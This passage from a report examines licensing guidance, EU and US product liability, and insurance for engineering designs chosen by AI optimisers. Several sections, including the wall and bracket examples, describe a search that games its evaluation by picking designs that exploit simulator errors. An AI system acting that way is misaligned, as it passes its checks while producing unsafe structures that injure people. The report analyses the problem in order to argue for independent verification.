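It is also unclear what an engineer would have to reproduce. If the requirement covers the whole search, it comes close to banning generative design, because nobody can repeat a search of 20,000 designs by hand. A more sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to analyse the chosen design and show that it works. But the engineer could then use the original finite element program, which is not AI, and any error in that program would appear again.

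In the UK, where engineers need no general state licence, professional bodies have a larger role. The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE) has published a position statement on AI that supports innovation while stressing professional accountability, human judgement and building safety. Traviss (2026) covered it in November in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*. A position statement gives a body's views and is not a mandatory standard.

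The surveyors' body RICS has gone further and made its AI standard mandatory for members and regulated firms from 9 March 2026, according to Ward (2026), in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*. According to RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard*, firms need a written register to help them assess AI tools and manage the risks, as well as policies on staff responsibilities and training. The policies must also cover how human judgement interacts with AI, for example through regular monitoring or "dip-samples" of outputs.

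Sampling suits a firm that uses AI for many similar reports, but it would be a poor check on a design search. If a simulator bug affects one design in 1,000, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including an affected design. The search may well select an affected design as the winner, so an engineer has to check the winner itself.

| Guidance | Does it bind? | Main check on AI output |
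|---|---|---|
| NCEES statement 6.10 (2025) | No | Independent checks before use |
| Idaho board (2026) | No, it shares the NCEES statement for consideration | Same as NCEES |
| Texas board (2024) | The rules it cites do | Review for completeness, accuracy and accepted principles |
| North Carolina board (2025) | The rule behind it does | Ability to reproduce the output without AI |
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | No | At least as much scrutiny as for human work |
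| RICS (2026) | Yes, for members and regulated firms | Policy on human oversight, such as sampling |

Contracts can create further duties. A couple of participants told the ACEC Research Institute that some infrastructure owners had begun to add AI provisions to engineering contracts, including disclosure and approval requirements. Under the ethics board's answer in Case 24-2, an engineer with such a contract would have to disclose the use of AI.

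### Discipline

There appears to be no published disciplinary case over AI-assisted plans, but boards do punish engineers for sealing work not done under their responsible charge. A disciplinary list from the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) includes an engineer whom another jurisdiction had disciplined for several violations, including this one.

The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order Rafael A. Blanco, PE* gives an example of the penalties an engineer can face. Blanco was charged with negligence for sealing documents that did not follow applicable engineering standards and for failing to keep the related calculations for three years. Under a settlement, the board imposed a reprimand, a $1,000 fine, about $1,700 in costs and two years of probation. The charges did not concern AI.

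The lack of cases is weak evidence that engineers are using AI safely. A board can punish an engineer for sealing a bad design without establishing which program produced it, so AI may have contributed to some cases without appearing in the record. The Florida case also suggests that engineers who use optimisers should keep the scoring function, the constraints, the simulator's version and settings, and the analysis of the winning design, because the final drawings alone can't show how the search reached its result.

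### Optimisers that exploit simulators

Case 24-2, the NCEES statement, the August ACEC report and the guidance from Texas, North Carolina and Idaho don't mention a search that exploits errors in its simulator. The faults they describe are mostly inaccurate statements, incomplete analyses, missing features and leaks of confidential data. The ACEC report comes closest when it warns of outputs that look technically correct but contain subtle errors or unsupported assumptions. It says subtle errors will likely become the main challenge as AI improves.

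The omission matters because an engineer could follow much of this guidance and still miss an exploit. Suppose an optimiser thins a concrete wall because its finite element model understates the shear force, as the model for Sleipner A did. The engineer reviews the drawings, which are complete and consistent. To meet North Carolina's requirement, the engineer then analyses the wall again without AI, using the same finite element model, and gets the same wrong force. This second run could count as the independent check that NCEES requires, since the NCEES statement doesn't exclude reusing the same model.

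A hand calculation would expose the error, and a conscientious engineer might well do one. Licensing boards can fairly argue that their general rules already require this, since engineers must be competent and understand the limits of their tools, and that no board can list every way software might fail. This is a convincing account of who is responsible. But the general rules are less helpful to an engineer who knows how to check a conventional design and has never learned that a search tends to select designs that benefit from the simulator's errors.

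Boards could address this with a short addition to their guidance. When software has chosen a design from many candidates, the engineer should check it with a method that the search did not use and that does not share the simulator's main assumptions. For the concrete wall, that could be a few lines of arithmetic. The engineer would also have to compare the score and constraints with everything the structure must do, because a second simulation can't reveal a load that the engineer left out of both simulations.

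## Liability and insurance when a generated design fails

A licensing board can discipline an engineer for sealing a bad design, but that does not compensate the person the design injured. In the European Union, the main route to compensation for injuries from everyday objects is the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces a 1985 law. The new directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that anyone was careless.

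### A bracket sold as a file

Suppose a software company sells an online program that generates brackets with AI and tests them in a finite element simulator. At thin inside corners, the simulator computes half the true stress. A design firm uses the program to generate a bracket for hanging a chair from a ceiling, and sells it as a printable file. A printing firm buys the file, then makes and sells the brackets.

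The optimiser has routed the load through a thin inside corner, where the simulator's error makes the design look strong. The calculated safety factor is 2, but the true factor is 1. The bracket holds for a few months, then breaks while the buyer is sitting in the chair. The fall breaks the buyer's wrist and damages the floor and a laptop that the buyer used only for work.

The buyer can claim for the wrist and the floor, but not for the bracket itself or the laptop, because the Directive excludes the defective product and property used only for professional purposes. Companies can't claim under it. If the bracket had broken in a factory and stopped production, the factory's owner would have to rely on a contract or national negligence law.

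The Directive defines products as movable things, and includes software and digital manufacturing files. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include a similar example of a defective computer-aided design file for a 3D-printed object that causes harm. The bracket, the file and the design program are therefore three separate products. Information is not a product, however, which could matter to the software company.

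### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The design's high score and the simulator exploit that led to the failure don't affect whether the bracket is defective. A warning to check the part before use would not make a weak bracket safe. But the buyer can't prove a defect just by showing that a later version of the software generates stronger brackets.

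The buyer normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court must presume some of this in certain situations, though a defendant can rebut each presumption. It presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

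The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A bracket that breaks under someone sitting in a chair is similar, so the buyer should have little trouble proving it was defective.

A defect in the simulator is harder to prove, but another presumption may help. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the buyer only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and add that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. If an expert simulated the corner again on a finer mesh and found twice the stress, the buyer would have a good case that the original simulator was at fault.

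A claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. For the bracket, this might include the records of the search and the mesh of the winning design. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can require a defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

These rules cover the parties to the case and leave disclosure by outsiders to national law. A buyer who sues only the printing firm may learn nothing about the simulator, because that firm never had the simulator's records. A design firm that kept no records would have nothing to disclose and would struggle to rebut a presumption, but a firm whose log shows that it ignored a warning might be worse off. Claims generally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear,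 so firms have reason to keep search records for at least a decade.

### Which firm is liable

| Firm | Product | Most promising defence |
|---|---|---|
| Printing firm | Bracket | Hard to find if the bracket was already too weak when sold |
| Design firm | Printable file | The printing firm used the wrong material or settings |
| Software company | Design program | The program supplied only information, or did not cause the harm |

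*The table applies the Directive to the hypothetical bracket.*

The printing firm is the easiest to sue because it made the defective bracket, even though it knew least about the simulator. Following the file exactly is no defence. When several firms are liable, the buyer can recover the full amount from any of them. If the printing firm pays, it can seek repayment from the other two under national law.

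The design firm is liable if the file was defective when the firm sold it. The firm could avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later, for example because the printing firm used a weaker plastic. If the buyer had printed the bracket at home, there would be no printing firm to sue, so the design firm would be the obvious defendant.

The law is unsettled on whether the software company is liable. The Directive makes manufacturers of components liable, including intangible ones, but a component must be integrated into or connected with the product. The design program is not part of the finished bracket, just as a lathe is not part of the bolts cut on it. If a court agrees, the buyer would have to show that the program was itself a defective product and that it caused the injury.

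The software company could argue that its program only supplied information. This defence is plausible if the program displays stresses to an engineer, who then draws the part, but weaker if the program produces the printable file, since such a file is a product. A court might even decide that the software company and the design firm developed the file jointly.

A court would also have to decide how much accuracy people can expect from a simulator. Every finite element program gives poor results on some meshes, and the company could argue that competent users know to refine those meshes. The buyer could answer that no user looks at the thousands of meshes in a search. The buyer's argument is stronger if the company advertises designs that are ready to print.

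If the court finds that the program was defective and caused the injury, the company can't reduce its liability to the buyer by blaming the design firm for failing to check. It also can't rely on a disclaimer, because the Directive bans contract terms that limit liability towards an injured person. That ban doesn't cover contracts between the firms, so a clause in the software licence could still leave the design firm with the whole cost if national contract law allows it.

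Many simulators are free and open source. Developers who supply one outside any commercial activity are not liable, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be held liable.

The three products may also fall under different laws. The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the European Union corrected in May from 9 December. Earlier products remain under the 1985 law, and people disputed whether that law covered software (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A bracket sold in January 2027 could therefore fall under the Directive while the simulator version behind it, released in 2025, remains under the 1985 law.

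### The undiscoverable-defect defence

A firm can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a software company can't escape liability just by showing that its staff were unaware of the bug.

The defence would probably fail for the bracket, because anyone could have found the weakness by hanging a heavy weight from it, and refining a mesh at a sharp corner is standard practice. Similarly, in a 1995 case about an exploding mineral-water bottle, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the equivalent defence under the old law because the general danger was already known, even though inspection might not have found the flaw in that particular bottle. That case concerned a manufacturing flaw, so it is only a partial guide to design flaws.

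Countries can depart from this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases. The Directive doesn't expressly allow a lower threshold, so the courts may have to decide whether one is lawful.

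Many countries were late in putting the Directive into national law. Less than four months before the 9 December 2026 deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft legislation, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

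The delay could affect the buyer, because a directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a country has adopted it. Where a country is late, the buyer might have to sue under its old law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### Buildings and professional negligence

Suppose an engineer uses the same kind of software to design an office building, and the optimiser thins a concrete floor because the simulator understates the stress. The floor cracks and the owner has to close the building. The building is not a product under the Directive because it is not movable, but a bracket or precast beam installed in it still is.

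Because the engineer has supplied a service, courts generally apply the law of professional negligence. In England, for example, the owner of a cracked floor must show not only the damage but also that the engineer failed to use the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession, and that this failure caused the loss.

This standard may protect an engineer who accepts a design that exploits a simulator error. If most competent engineers would have trusted the program, the engineer may not have been negligent, even though the floor was unsafe. But courts can reject a common practice that has no logical basis, and the owner could cite professional guidance that calls for independent checks. As more engineers learn that optimisers exploit simulator errors, failing to check for them will become harder to defend.

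A contract can make a designer liable even without negligence. The contractor MT Højgaard designed foundations for the Robin Rigg offshore wind farm using an international standard that contained an error, which made the joints appear much stronger than they were. The joints failed, and repairs cost about €26 million. The trial judge found that Højgaard had not been negligent, but in 2017 the UK Supreme Court held it liable because the contract required a 20-year design life. The error in the standard resembles a simulator fault, since in both cases a designer can follow the accepted method carefully and still get an unsafe result.

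The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some claims involving AI, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over reviving such rules.

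### US law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, but many states consider a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Others consider it defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

An optimiser's records could help a claimant who needs to show that an alternative design existed. If the search log contains a bracket that weighs 10 grams more and has twice the true strength, the claimant can cite that bracket from the defendant's files. The claimant would still need a reliable simulation or a physical test to establish its strength, because the scores in the log come from the faulty simulator.

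US courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the design of its app. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't establish how a court would treat an engineering simulator.

Engineers who provide professional services generally have to meet their profession's ordinary standard of care and are not subject to strict liability. The same faulty simulation could therefore make a bracket manufacturer liable without fault, while a building's owner would have to prove the engineer was negligent.

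Design-software licences commonly state that users must verify the results, and limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid. US courts often enforce such limits between businesses. The contractor M.A. Mortenson used Timberline's software to prepare a construction bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000, the Washington Supreme Court upheld a licence term that limited Mortenson's damages to the price of the software. An engineer who loses money because of a simulator error could face the same result. An injured bystander who never accepted the licence can usually sue in tort.

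### How insurers have responded

Professional indemnity insurance, often called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance in the United States, covers claims that a professional's mistake caused a loss. Insurers have begun to take AI into account, but much of the evidence concerns businesses in general or professions other than engineering.

Soupel (2026) reports in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance* that insurers increasingly consider how a business uses AI when they set premiums and terms. In *Shadow AI risk widens as governance frameworks lag behind* (Rosanes, 2026), John Farley of the broker Gallagher explains what underwriters want at policy renewal. For architects and engineers, Lucas (2026) argues in *AI won't sink A&E firms. Poor governance will* that the professional seal keeps a human accountable for each decision and that firms should build their AI governance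 around it.

The evidence of exclusions is clearer. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. In July, *Why AI risk management starts with a written policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that insurers were excluding generative AI from standard policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

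Whether a generated design is insured can depend on how a policy's exclusion defines AI. If the definition includes only systems trained on data, as the Texas board's definition of AI software does, a firm could lose cover for brackets designed by a neural network but keep it for brackets designed by an evolutionary algorithm.

Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the engineer did the work. Suppose an engineer uses AI to design a floor in 2026, the insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2028 and the owner claims in 2029. The engineer may have no cover, even though the 2026 policy had no such exclusion.

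The effect of AI on engineers' premiums is much less clear. Lucas (2026), in *The A&E claims market has entered a new normal*, reports that million-dollar claims against architects and engineers are increasingly replacing five-figure settlements, and attributes this to systemic factors. Higher premiums in that market therefore wouldn't show that insurers are charging for AI. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that underwriters see rising losses among lawyers as the use of AI grows, but lawyers' mistakes with AI, such as citing cases that don't exist, are a poor guide to the cost of a weak floor. Research by the broker Everywhen ranks AI mistakes first among professional indemnity risks (Actuarial Post, *AI overtakes traditional concerns as the biggest PI risk*), but a ranking doesn't measure losses or prices.

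### Does liability improve verification?

The argument for strict liability is that firms forced to pay for failures will test their designs whenever testing costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a design firm has a 2% chance each year of a €2 million claim caused by a simulator exploit, an expected loss of €40,000. If €2,000 of load tests would prevent 90% of that loss, the firm saves €34,000 by testing.

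Liability often falls on the firm that signs or sells the design, which may be unable to inspect the simulator. Licences commonly keep the code secret, and an engineer in responsible charge of a project usually can't make a vendor reveal it. Suppose 1,000 design firms use the same faulty simulator and, even though all of them test, each still expects €4,000 of harm a year, or €4 million in total. The software company might be able to remove the fault for €500,000. No design firm would pay that much to avoid a €4,000 loss, and if licences protect the software company, it has little legal reason to pay either. If it had to bear more than an eighth of the remaining harm, the repair would pay for itself within a year.

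This objection is a strong argument for making software companies share the cost, but a weaker excuse for the firm that signs the design. The firm can test a bracket by hanging a weight from it, and an engineer can estimate the forces in a floor by hand. Neither check requires the simulator's source code or an understanding of why the simulator is wrong. Such checks are harder for a complicated building, because the firm can't load it until it breaks.

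Extending liability to suppliers has drawbacks too. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines US suppliers of polymers for medical implants after their liability risk rose sharply. Innovation in the implants fell considerably. Simulator companies might likewise stop selling to makers of safety-critical parts, or raise their prices. The study measured innovation rather than safety, so it doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off.

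Insurance weakens the incentive to test if careful and careless firms pay the same premium. A broad exclusion can leave an injured person with a claim against a firm that can't pay. Insurers could instead make cover for optimised designs conditional on a load test or an independent calculation. Asking only whether a firm has an AI policy would not show whether it makes these checks.
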